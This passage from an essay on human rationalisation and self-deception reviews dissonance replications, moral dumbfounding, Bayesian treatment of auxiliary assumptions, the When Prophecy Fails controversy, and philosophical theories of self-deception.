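Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked people to write an essay against their own views, reminding some that they could refuse and telling others to write it. People who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more. To test this prediction, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024).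 They based the design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had found a very large effect with ten people in each group. In nearly every laboratory the essay had to argue for higher tuition fees, while a control group suggested other topics for the university to consider.

| Group | How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | Average move towards the policy (on a 1 to 9 scale) | How conflicted they felt (1 to 5) |
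| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argued for the policy, reminded that they could refuse | 6.50 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on other topics, reminded that they could refuse | 6.91 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Arguing for the policy had a small effect, whether or not the students felt free. They moved from about 1.6 to 2.6 on a scale where 9 meant strong agreement, so most still opposed the policy afterwards.

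The replication therefore counts against the claim that people must feel free for an act to change their attitude. It did not vary payment, so it did not repeat Festinger and Carlsmith's comparison. It also did not test other kinds of dissonance, such as what people may feel after choosing between two products. The small effect of writing fits Festinger's original emphasis on inconsistency, but the students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments for higher fees. Those who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the control group. However, among those reminded that they could refuse, the students who felt worst while writing ended up least favourable to the policy. This is a problem for the theory if discomfort drives the change, although the researchers did not design the study to test that.

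Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free, which might have been enough to produce dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that the low-choice group felt even freer in nine earlier studies, which researchers had interpreted as support for dissonance theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer favoured higher fees more after arguing for them. But a student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when writing in favour of them and also be harder to persuade. Sleegers and colleagues agree that they have not disproved the theory. They also point out that most of the earlier essay experiments had fewer than 25 people per group, which makes their large effects hard to trust.

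### Moral dumbfounding

If people often make up reasons after reaching a judgement, refuting those reasons should not change the judgement. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues tested this in 2000 with a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students they interviewed thought this was wrong. When students mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many gave up one argument after another but kept their verdict, and some admitted that they could not explain it. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*. He concluded that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, which people then defend as a lawyer defends a client.

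Critics replied that the students did have reasons, but the interviewer had disallowed them. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, asked people whether they believed the story's assurances, and many did not. Someone who doubts that siblings could have sex without harming their relationship has an ordinary reason to condemn it, and an interviewer can't remove that reason by repeating that no harm occurred. Once the researchers excluded people with such reasons, very few dumbfounded people remained.

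Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer, in a commentary on Cushman, describe a more direct test of stated reasons. Dahl and colleagues asked people about pushing one person to his death to save five others, and 81 per cent thought it would be wrong. Nearly half of these people pointed out that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. In a second study, the victim had instead tried to kill the other five, and only 27 per cent thought it wrong to push him. The reason people gave in the first study did matter to the judgement. A defender of Haidt could reply that intuitions may also respond to a victim's guilt, and that people had correctly guessed what moved them. Even so, their explanations were accurate, unlike those in the choice blindness experiments.

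### Could rationalisation be useful?

Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks inventing reasons after an act often improves people's reasoning, though most psychologists treat it as an error. Much human behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which guide action without going through beliefs and desires. They usually guide it well, because natural selection, past rewards or generations of cultural experience have shaped them. A person can do the sensible thing without knowing why. If she then works out which beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and adopts them, she gains the information contained in the instinct, habit or norm in a form she can reason with. Cushman calls the result a "useful fiction". It is a fiction because the new belief did not cause the act.

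His example from Fiji shows how this might work. Custom there forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which contain toxins that are dangerous to babies. A mother might avoid a forbidden fish only because other mothers do, then notice that she avoids it and ask what belief would make this reasonable. Several beliefs would, so she has to consider how well each one explains her behaviour and how plausible it was to begin with. Suppose she initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the fish harms babies, and that sensible mothers would avoid a harmful fish 90 per cent of the time and a harmless one 30 per cent of the time. In 100 such cases, mothers would avoid the fish in 18 of the 20 where it is harmful and 24 of the 80 where it is harmless. If she treats her own avoidance as a sensible decision, she should raise her estimate that the fish is harmful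 to 18 in 42, or about 43 per cent.

She can now go beyond the custom, which covered only what she ate. If the fish is dangerous to babies, she should not feed it to her baby, and perhaps not to a sick relative either. She may also wrongly infer that some harmless related species are dangerous, because the taboo includes them too.

Dahl and Waltzer point out that most of the Fijian mothers researchers interviewed believed the taboo foods were risky, which undermines Cushman's description of them as simply following a norm. But a mother who had rationalised the taboo years earlier would give the same answer. To find out whether the belief or the avoidance came first, researchers would need to ask women about the fish before they began to avoid it.

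Stafford's main complaint is that psychologists have exaggerated the evidence for rationalisation in general. The gap between the $1 and $20 groups in the 1959 study was 1.40 points on an eleven-point scale, or about 13 per cent of its length. In a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, people who chose between two household items later valued the chosen one more and the rejected one less, by about 0.9 points on an eight-point scale. In a 2010 study by Sharot and colleagues, people who wrongly believed they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations raised their rating of the "chosen" one by less than a tenth of a point out of six. Nobody in these studies had to abandon one firm belief for another. Tierney and Uhlmann add that, in studies that follow people over time, attitudes predict later behaviour much better than behaviour predicts later attitudes.

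Cushman accepts that the effects are small, but says that his theory predicts this. Sharot and colleagues picked the destination at random, so the choice contained no information about what the traveller would enjoy. Someone in a travel agency who feels drawn to Greece and tries to work out why can learn more from her feeling. This reply is fair, but it means that these experiments can't show that rationalisation is useful. The commentator Wim De Neys offers better evidence. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Some people quickly give the right answer, five cents, but can only give a correct justification for it after they have had time to think.

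Ellis and Schwitzgebel argue that Cushman has left out the standard case, in which someone like Dana finds her excuses before she acts. Those excuses draw on her wish for the money, which is no guide to whether she may keep it. They also hide her real reason from anyone who might argue with it. Jake Quilty-Dunn cites an experiment in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had just eaten cashews. Eating beef is no evidence about what cows feel, so the jerky eaters had nothing to learn from having done it. Quilty-Dunn thinks that such changes in belief protect people's sense of their own goodness and competence, and so keep them motivated.

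In his reply, Cushman distinguishes self-serving rationalisation, which usually makes reasoning worse, from a "self-benefitting" kind, which usually improves it. He leaves open whether one mechanism produces both. The distinction answers the charge that he ignored cases like Dana's, but researchers still don't know how common the beneficial kind is. Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg doubt that it is common in modern life, where people make many important decisions only once or twice. They imagine a worker who saves little for retirement because, without realising it, she has copied her older colleagues. She invents her own reason and adopts it. If she knew the real cause, she might notice that her colleagues have a better pension plan.

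### Not knowing why, and knowing better

The worker does not know why she saves so little or that she will be short of money. Dana may not know her motive either, but she knows that she has a twenty. A person's account of her motives can therefore be false whether or not she is right about the facts, so a made-up explanation is weak evidence that she still has an accurate model of the facts. It is relevant only if she is explaining away a disputed fact and something in her behaviour fits the truth better than what she says she believes.

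One way to look for such behaviour is to raise the stakes. A shopper who can win $100 by naming the true cause of her choice will still talk about the weave, because she has no better explanation. Jason D'Cruz, another commentator, describes a scientist who tells herself that her colleagues criticise her research because they can't appreciate its originality. If she is partly aware that she made this up, an approaching tenure decision may lead her to take the criticism seriously, but if she has come to believe it completely, she may carry on as before and lose her job.

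A scientist who accepts a criticism only when her job depends on it may have suspected all along that it was right, or she may not have thought hard about it until then. Her earlier behaviour is more informative. If her critics had named an experiment that would expose the flaw, and she had kept finding reasons not to run it, she probably had some idea of how it would turn out.

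## How excuses shield a claim from tests

A scientist can protect a claim by avoiding an experiment that would test it, or by running the experiment and explaining away the result. She can explain it away because a claim rarely predicts anything by itself. For example, a dragon in the garage should leave footprints in flour only if it walks on the floor. The assumption that it walks is an *auxiliary assumption*, one needed to draw a testable prediction from a claim. If no footprints appear, the owner can give up either the belief that there is a dragon or the assumption that it walks.

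Scientists face the same choice, as the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018) explains in *How to never be wrong*. After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that its orbit did not fit Newton's theory of gravitation. But the predicted orbit assumed that they knew about everything large enough to pull on the planet. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently dropped that assumption and showed that an unseen planet would account for the irregularities. Astronomers observed that planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. It does not, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without it.

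The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a failed experiment shows that at least one of a group of hypotheses is wrong, but not which one. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended this to all beliefs about the world. Building on earlier work by the philosopher Michael Strevens and others, Gershman uses probability theory to work out how much the failure should lower confidence in each hypothesis.

### Sharing out the blame

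Suppose an astronomer is 90 per cent sure of Newton's theory (h) and 60 per cent sure that no unknown planet is pulling on Uranus (a), and that the two beliefs are independent. She then observes an irregular orbit (d). To keep the sums simple, assume that this result is impossible if h and a are both true, and certain otherwise. Out of 100 such situations:

| Possibility | Before the observation | After it |
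| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory true, no unknown planet | 54 | 0 |
| Theory true, unknown planet | 36 | 36 |
| Theory false, no unknown planet | 6 | 6 |
| Theory false, unknown planet | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

The theory is true in 36 of the remaining 46 situations, so its probability falls only from 90 to 78 per cent. The auxiliary assumption is true in 6 of the 46, so its probability collapses from 60 to 13 per cent. In symbols:

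P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a)) ÷ (1 − P(h) × P(a)) = 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.78

The astronomer doesn't have to want Newton to be right to blame the assumption that there was no unknown planet. She blames it mostly because she was less sure of it than of his theory. If she had been 95 per cent sure of the assumption, her confidence in the theory would have fallen to 31 per cent, and her confidence in the assumption only to 66 per cent.

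The excuse also has to fit the result. An unknown planet might have pulled Uranus in some other way. If such a planet would produce the observed orbit only half the time, and the orbit is still certain if the theory is false, the theory's probability falls to 64 per cent instead of 78.

### When excuses should sink a claim

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is reasonable when there are independent grounds for doubting it, and more so when someone can check it. In the 1920s Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson disagreed about whether certain materials gave off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants reported seeing flashes on a screen, and Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick settled the matter by testing the assistants and finding that Pettersson's reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been present.

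Philosophers often call an excuse "ad hoc" if someone invents it just to rescue a claim. In Gershman's analysis, the term only means that the assumption was improbable beforehand but would explain the result very well. Using such an assumption is not an error in itself, but it makes the overall explanation less probable, and this effect grows when a claim needs a new excuse for each test.

The original numbers can also be applied to a claim that fails five tests, each relying on a different auxiliary assumption with a 60 per cent chance of being true. If the claim is true, it has a 40 per cent chance of failing each test. If it is false, it is certain to fail. Each failure therefore has a *likelihood ratio* of 0.4, meaning that it is 0.4 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The claim's probability starts at 90 per cent and falls to 78, 59, 37, 19 and then 8 per cent.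 Each excuse is plausible on its own, but after the third failure the claim is more likely false than true.

The result is different if all five tests rely on the same assumption, for example that a particular sensor works. The claim falls to 78 per cent after the first failure and stays there, because the other tests will fail whether the claim is false or the sensor is broken. Someone who suspects the sensor learns nothing by using it again and needs a different one.

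The dragon's owner is in the first situation, because the flour, heat and paint tests each require a new excuse. She could avoid this by saying at the start that her dragon is invisible, weightless and so on, and then no failed test would count against her claim. But her claim would be much less probable from the start. If each of five such properties has a 40 per cent chance, a dragon has only about a one in a hundred chance of having all five.

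### Whether people reason this way

Gershman argues that holding on to a belief despite contrary evidence does not by itself show irrationality. He extends this argument even to polarisation, in which people who disagree move further apart after seeing the same evidence. A simple model of prior beliefs could not explain polarisation, but Jern and colleagues showed in 2014 that a model in which readers suspect researchers of slanting their findings can produce it. A supporter of the death penalty who reads that it does not deter murder may become surer that such researchers are biased, and therefore surer that the death penalty does deter murder. There may be little polarisation to explain, however, since replications have rarely found it.

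An experiment by Dorfman, Bhui, Hughes and Gershman gives a better reason to take the theory seriously. People looked for gold by choosing between two mines. Some were told that a tycoon would sometimes secretly fill a mine with gold, and others that a bandit would sometimes fill it with rocks. Rocks are more informative when there is a tycoon, because he never puts them there, and gold is more informative when there is a bandit. People adjusted in the right direction, learning relatively more from rocks when told about the tycoon and from gold when told about the bandit. They also tended to learn more from good results overall, as one would expect if wishes had some effect too.

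The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks the Bayesian account is wrong about how people acquire and change beliefs, and that the evidence fits a "psychological immune system" that protects the believer. Gershman regarded the question as unresolved because nobody had systematically measured people's assumptions and probabilities in advance and checked whether their excuses followed from them. Researchers could tell the accounts apart by offering people the same excuse for a rival's claim, since a person who blames the sensor because sensors are unreliable should accept that excuse from anyone.

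### Claims that no test can touch

When the facts go against a claim, some people deny that facts could settle it. In *Why People "Fly from Facts"* (2015), Campbell and Friesen describe a conversation in which someone cites a study linking vaccines to autism. When told that the study's author lost his medical licence and that later research found no link, the person replies that parents still have a right to decide for their children.

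Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, tested this move in four experiments. In one, they showed 174 American supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage supposed scientific facts that either backed or contradicted their position. People on both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion rather than fact when the facts contradicted their position. In another, 117 religious participants read either an article critical of religion or a neutral one. After the critical article, highly religious people relied more on reasons that no evidence could refute, such as faith, and less on factual ones.

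The other two experiments looked at what people gain from untestability when nobody is attacking their beliefs. When the researchers presented their beliefs as untestable, religious believers held them with more conviction, and political partisans took more extreme positions and criticised their opponents more severely. Friesen and colleagues, quoted in Rees (2014), *Why are unfalsifiable beliefs so attractive?*, suggest that motives such as self-worth and belonging to a valued group had "temporarily trumped" accuracy.

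A person can have both factual and moral reasons for a view, and it is sensible to rely on the moral ones after losing the factual argument. But whether an issue is factual should not depend on which facts the experimenter presents. The marriage experiment is therefore good evidence of motivated reasoning, but weak evidence of a retained model, because people changed the basis for their view only after they had seen the facts.

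Some belief systems turn criticism or contrary evidence into support, and philosophers call these systems self-validating. Conspiracy theories are a clear example. Gershman quotes the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who point out that people who believe in powerful, secretive agents have a reason to distrust anyone who debunks the theory, since the debunker may be working for those agents. One excuse can also require another. People who deny the Holocaust have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they claim that the Jews emigrated, they must explain why immigration statistics show otherwise, and if they call the statistics false, they must explain who falsified them and why.

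Many believers learned these defences from other believers, along with the claim itself, and can recite them without having thought about what a test would find.

### What a ready excuse reveals

People can prepare an excuse for a bad result they don't expect, just as they insure houses they expect to remain standing. This is a problem for the inference from the dragon in *Belief in Belief*, which assumes that the owner needs an excuse only for a test he expects to find nothing.

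She may also expect a bad result for an innocent reason. Perhaps she tried flour last winter, found no prints and sincerely concluded that the dragon floats. She would then expect a second flour test to fail, but she would have no such reason to expect failure from a new test, such as measuring carbon dioxide in the air. An owner who pictures an empty garage would expect both tests to fail.

The owner may instead have a sincere theory in which dragons leave no trace. Serious theories sometimes predict things that are hard to detect. When Wolfgang Pauli proposed the particle now known as the neutrino in 1930, he expected it to be extremely hard to detect, and physicists did not find it until 1956. But a real theory specifies what would and would not leave a trace. The visitor could ask the owner to write down all the dragon's properties. Only then would the visitor choose a test that those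 properties do not rule out. A sincere theorist should accept that this test might find something. If the owner adds a new property instead, her excuses do not come from the theory she wrote down.

The garage owner may simply be quick-witted. Anyone who understands why a visitor wants flour can see that a smooth floor would be embarrassing, and can think of an excuse whatever they expect the flour to show. Her response to tests that look alike would reveal more. Suppose a water heater in the garage makes a noise like heavy breathing, which a microphone would pick up. A merely quick-witted owner will make excuses about the microphone just as she did about the flour. If she welcomes the microphone but refuses the flour, she probably knows what each test would find.

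A ready excuse is therefore evidence that the owner still tracks the facts, but its strength depends on how often sincere believers would have one too. If 90 per cent of owners who still track the facts would have an excuse ready, and so would 60 per cent of sincere believers, hearing one should move a visitor from even odds to only 3 to 2 that the owner still tracks the facts.

Other behaviour would be more informative. If the owner remarks that visitors never find anything before anyone has proposed a test, she is not just reacting to a suggestion. If she will bet $100 that an unfamiliar instrument will detect nothing, she expects that result, and quick thinking alone would not explain why. However, someone who sincerely believed in a dragon that leaves no trace would make the same prediction and bet.

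To distinguish her from that believer, the visitor needs to see whether she acts as if the dragon exists when nobody is asking about it. If she says that it is dangerous but lets her grandchildren play in the garage, she probably doesn't expect them to meet it. Even this test gets weaker with every excuse. A dragon with no heat and no body can't hurt anyone, so a sincere believer could let the children play there too. By the end of Sagan's conversation, a believer in the dragon would do very little differently from anyone else.

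### When Prophecy Fails

The most famous study of a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails*, by Festinger, Riecken and Schachter (1956). Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to these messages, a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The followers practised a password and removed all the metal from their clothes. One of the most committed, a doctor named Charles Laughead, lost his job at a university health centre for promoting her teachings.

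On the night, Martin sent the group out to her backyard several times to meet saucers that did not come. Early on the 21st she received a new message saying the group had spread so much light that humanity had won a reprieve. The followers, who had refused most interviews until then, now contacted the press themselves. Festinger and his co-authors concluded that committed believers who support one another can keep a belief after events refute it, and will try harder to convert others. A year later, Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance.

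These believers behaved very differently from the dragon's owner. They accepted a public, dated test, prepared for the claim to prove true, and made an excuse only after it failed. Even if the original account is right, it describes people rescuing a claim they had sincerely believed, and gives little reason to think they had a more accurate model all along.

The account may not be right. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with contemporary magazines and the researchers' own notes, which had recently become available in Festinger's archive. According to Kelly, the group had sought converts for months before the flood date. Laughead published the prophecy in a magazine in September and announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. In their notes, Festinger and Schachter described him and others working hard to persuade five teenage visitors that they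 were among the 144,000 who would be saved. If the group was already recruiting, its calls to the press are much weaker evidence that the failed prophecy made it recruit more.

The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a report on Kelly's findings, puts the researchers and their paid observers at a third of the group's members. One observer claimed to have dreamed that a luminous man rescued her from a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation. Henry Riecken, one of the researchers, became "Brother Henry", and Martin regarded him as spiritually important. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken returned to the house and said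 his doubts were gone. Martin then brightened and wrote the message about the reprieve.

Laughead's reply sounds like belief in belief, since he talked about what he had given up and didn't mention any evidence for saucers. He also admitted that he had struggled with his faith in recent months. But he was trying to comfort a man he thought was in distress, so his words may not reflect what he expected.

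Kelly also argues that the belief did not last. The group broke up, and Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she "really didn't expect" the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. The 24 volumes of Martin's teachings that her later followers compiled contain no defence of the prophecy or the reprieve. Kelly calls her remark a recantation, but it looks more like another excuse. She had gone out into the backyard on a December night to meet a spaceship, so she probably did expect it to pick her up. Martin and Laughead seem to have held on to the rescue by reinterpreting it as spiritual rather than physical.

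Belief in the flood prophecy did not last long, though even Kelly accepts that members defended it for some days. At least Martin and the Laugheads, however, went on believing that extraterrestrials were in contact with her. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that their commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed, and that Kelly should have paid more attention to this. Kelly had already argued that Festinger and his co-authors claimed more, namely that people kept faith with the specific prophecy. His argument is stronger on that point. In Gershman's terms, though, the episode is an ordinary case of people keeping a central claim while blaming an auxiliary assumption, here that the messages gave a reliable date.

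Studies of other groups do not support the book's prediction about recruitment. Hardyck and Braden reported in 1962 that members of a Pentecostal group did not start seeking converts after the apocalypse they expected did not come. Studies of a Baha'i group and of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed prophecies reduced enthusiasm or recruitment. Some scholars of religion still maintain that most groups survive such failures, but Kelly objects that collapsed groups are harder to find and study.

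In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones defend the wider theory. They point out that Festinger and his co-authors predicted stronger belief only under five conditions and did not claim that it would last for ever. The conditions appeared in the original book, before the later groups failed to behave as predicted, so they were not an after-the-fact excuse of the kind the theory describes. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also cite a more controlled study from 1975, in which Christians read an article claiming that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine came to believe more strongly in his divinity. Since the readers decided whether to accept the article, those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

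The Chicago case is still an example of people explaining away a failed prediction, but it is small and contaminated, and there is no good evidence that they had seen the failure coming. Martin did learn to avoid another failed prediction, and within two years she was telling an Arizona newspaper that even a person who received messages from extraterrestrials could not know the hour of a cataclysm.

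## How one mind could hold two accounts of the facts

Dorothy Martin went out into her backyard to meet a spaceship, and a single account of the facts, in which the ship was coming, is enough to explain what she did. The dragon's owner says there is a dragon in her garage but predicts the results of tests as if the garage were empty, so she seems to hold two accounts. Philosophers have long asked whether one mind can hold two accounts at once, mostly in debates about self-deception.

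The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a typical case. Ellen says she is doing well in biology and doesn't need to look at her test results, because she knows she missed nothing. When her teacher tries to catch her after class, she rushes off. She ignores the teacher's email, headed "your class performance", and dreads reading it.

### Two paradoxes

One way to understand Ellen is to compare her with someone who deceives another person. When Dana tells the newspaper seller that her bill is a one, she knows that it is a twenty and intends him to believe otherwise. If Ellen deceives herself in the same way, she believes as the deceiver that she is failing, and as the victim that she is not. Philosophers call the problem of holding both beliefs at the same moment the *static paradox*. The *dynamic paradox* concerns how she gets into that state. A trick does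 not usually work on someone who knows about it, but Ellen would have to fall for a trick that she was carrying out herself.

A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible. Most still think it is possible, and some of them still compare it to lying, because the comparison explains why self-deception differs from an innocent mistake and why people blame one another for it.

The static paradox is less serious than it looks. A man can believe that he posted a letter and also believe that it is still in his coat, so long as he never thinks about both at once. He then holds two contradictory beliefs without believing the contradiction itself. Holding both in full awareness seems impossible, so a theory of this kind has to explain what keeps Ellen from comparing her two beliefs.

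Forgetting can solve the dynamic paradox. The philosopher Alfred Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, imagines a forgetful prankster called Ike, who writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class that day. Ike knows this is false, but expects to have forgotten by the time he rereads it. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. He has deceived himself on purpose without holding both beliefs at once. But people like Ellen don't make such plans, and she dodges her teacher on the spot. Ike's case also can't explain how someone could keep an accurate account of the facts, because he has lost his by the time the trick works.

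### Davidson's divided mind

In the 1980s the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that contradictory beliefs can exist together if a boundary in the mind keeps them apart. On this account, Ellen's belief that she is failing makes her want to believe the opposite, and the boundary stops her from noticing that the two beliefs conflict. Other philosophers have proposed a deeper division, in which a deceiving part of the mind has its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, say these views take the comparison with deceiving other people seriously, because one part of the self actively manipulates information.

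Davidson thought self-deceivers must be aware that the evidence is against them, since otherwise they would have no reason to treat it unfairly. His account explains how Ellen can be so good at avoiding the truth. She ignores an email about her performance, but she would presumably open one about a change of classroom. To tell them apart, she needs some idea of which messages contain bad news.

The main objection is that the boundary is proposed only to explain self-deception. Even philosophers who think that self-deception is intentional mostly agree that a theory of it should use only what William Talbott calls "innocent" divisions, those already needed to explain ordinary behaviour. In the split-brain patient P.S., surgery had created a real division between what guided his left hand and what he could say. Ellen has had no surgery that would explain how a division could let her belief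 guide her feet when the teacher approaches but keep it out of her conscious thoughts. Some psychologists report that people can pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them, which would make such a division less unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this research controversial, and some philosophers doubt that it applies to self-deception.

### Audi, Gendler and the professed belief

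Robert Audi avoids the contradiction by giving Ellen only one belief. She unconsciously believes that she is failing. She is sincere when she says that she is doing well, but she does not believe it. This fits her behaviour, since she acts as if she is failing even while she talks as if she is passing.

But if Ellen doesn't believe that she is doing well, it is hard to see how she has deceived herself. The philosopher Kevin Lynch thinks people in this position are more like escapists, who know the truth and avoid thinking about it. Mele asks why a sincere speaker wouldn't at least partly believe what she says. Lynch's objection is partly about the word "self-deception", since an escapist who goes on professing the opposite still has a retained model. Mele's objection is harder to answer, because Audi has to explain how someone can be sincere without believing what she says.

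Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández offer an answer to both by suggesting that self-deceivers are wrong about their own minds. On their view, Ellen thinks she believes that she is passing, but she doesn't believe it. Her false belief about herself explains why she sounds sincere and what she is deceived about. Their view is very close to the narrower sense of belief in belief.

In *Self-Deception as Pretense*, Gendler (2007) argues that a self-deceived person makes believe that what she professes is true, often while believing the opposite. Most make-believe stops when the game does, but hers would feel as vivid to her as a belief and would guide what she does in a wide range of circumstances. Gendler thinks this explains why self-deception tends to be unstable. Someone who is pretending needs no new evidence to stop, only a situation in which the disadvantages of pretending are too great.

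Even small children can pretend without losing track of the facts. In an experiment by Golomb and Kuersten, adults held a pretend picnic with children, using Playdough as a cookie, and then actually bit into the Playdough. The children were surprised and even disturbed, so they must have known all along that it was Playdough.

Gendler's critics question whether the state she describes is really pretence. She draws on David Velleman's view that belief is by nature directed at truth, but Porcher argues in *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* that she confuses the state of belief with the process that forms it. A mother who convinces herself that her son is innocent may have reasoned very badly, but the result can still be a belief. Another problem is that the more situations the pretence guides Ellen in, the more it resembles a belief, but if it guides her in only a few, it no longer explains why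 she seems so convinced.

### Van Leeuwen and religious credence

The account that Neil Van Leeuwen developed for religion also gives people two attitudes to the facts, but without requiring them to hide anything from themselves. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that the word "belief" covers at least two attitudes, much as "jade" covers two minerals. One is *factual belief*, such as the belief that there are almonds in the cupboard. It has three characteristic features:

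1. It guides action in every setting where it is relevant. Someone who pretends that a sofa is a spaceship still uses what she knows about the sofa when she climbs on it.
2. It supplies the background for other attitudes. People who imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat go on to imagine it sinking, because they believe that it is marble and that marble sinks. Imagining this does not make them believe that the statue is in the sea.
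3. Contrary evidence tends to destroy it. A person who thinks the water cooler is full stops thinking so when she sees that it is empty.

The other attitude, *religious credence*, generally lacks these features. People feel that they ought to hold it, they elaborate on it freely, and they take it from special authorities. Van Leeuwen cites research by Astuti and Harris among the Vezo of Madagascar, who speak of their ancestors as powerful when building a tomb or interpreting a dream, but in other contexts treat death as the complete end of a person. He also cites Sauvayre's finding that, in 71 per cent of cases, people finally left a cult because of a conflict of values, such as concluding that the guru had behaved immorally.

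The attitude can also be about secular subjects. A history student who misreads a textbook may factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine, while a committed Maoist may have something like a religious credence that they caused none. If Van Leeuwen is right, the Maoist could also have a factual belief about the famine, which would be his retained model. He would contradict himself no more than someone who pretends that a sofa is a spaceship while knowing that it is a sofa.

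The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne reply that most religious people believe what they say. Coyne posted the abstract of their paper in *I’m a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry* (2015), on his website Why Evolution Is True. They argue that Van Leeuwen's thesis contradicts a lot of evidence about religiously motivated behaviour. They also point out that irrational beliefs of all kinds are incoherent and resist refutation, which they think shows that people hold them as factual. People don't need to defend something they only imagine against scientific evidence. Boudry and Coyne call the refusal to accept that others hold wildly implausible beliefs "disbelief in belief".

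In *Meta-atheism*, Rey (2009) finds it hard to believe that the standard arguments for God's existence really persuade anyone, because they seem so bad. The same charge could apply to him. People routinely find arguments weaker when they dislike the conclusion, so his reaction is poor evidence about what Aquinas believed.

In *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics*, his reply to Boudry and Coyne, Van Leeuwen accuses them of recognising only two types of religious person. A "faker" pretends to believe, like the atheist clergy Dennett and LaScola studied, who did so to keep their positions. A "fanatic" acts on religious doctrine in every setting, as Boudry and Coyne think the September 11 terrorists did, expecting to meet virgins in paradise. Van Leeuwen estimates that if even 5 per cent of the men who profess a literal reading of the Qur'an were fanatics in this sense, there would be 20 million of them.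 But there were 545 suicide bombings in 2014, the worst year on record at the time.

The numbers support this argument less than they seem to. A man can be certain that martyrs go to paradise and still not become a suicide bomber, because he thinks the bombing would be murder or wants to see his children grow up. Similarly, many people factually believe that exercise would lengthen their lives but don't exercise. Van Leeuwen does show that extremists are a poor guide to what goes on in the minds of most believers.

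Schwitzgebel raises better objections in his review of Van Leeuwen's 2023 book *Religion as Make-Believe* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He accepts that some people have what the book calls two "maps" of the world. Someone at a Passover meal may say that God spared the firstborn sons and readily agree elsewhere that this never happened. But he objects that Van Leeuwen has no systematic evidence of how common such people are, and that uncertainty could explain much of what Van Leeuwen attributes to a second attitude. For example, a member of an American church told fellow believers that a shock from a coffeemaker was a demonic attack, but also repaired the coffeemaker. Doing both would be sensible for someone who was 75 per cent sure that a demon had caused the shock.

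Schwitzgebel also points out that people feel they have to reconcile their religion with science. A person who imagines that the Earth is young feels no conflict with geology. A creationist who says that the Earth is young usually says that the geologists are wrong, and a believer who accepts the geology usually reinterprets the creation story as a myth or metaphor. Neither would need to do this if they held their religious and scientific views with two separate attitudes.

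In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, Levy objects that beliefs on other subjects also stop guiding people when the context changes, and that supernatural beliefs often guide behaviour outside religious settings. If so, a change of behaviour between church and home is weak evidence of a special attitude, though it could still be evidence that the person has information she is not using in church.

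### Mele's account without the hidden truth

Mele thinks that both paradoxes come from the comparison with lying, and that ordinary self-deception is not much like lying. He gives four conditions that are together enough for a person to deceive herself in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. She treats relevant evidence in a way that her motives have biased.
3. This treatment causes the belief, and not by some freak route.
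4. The evidence she has supports the opposite conclusion better.

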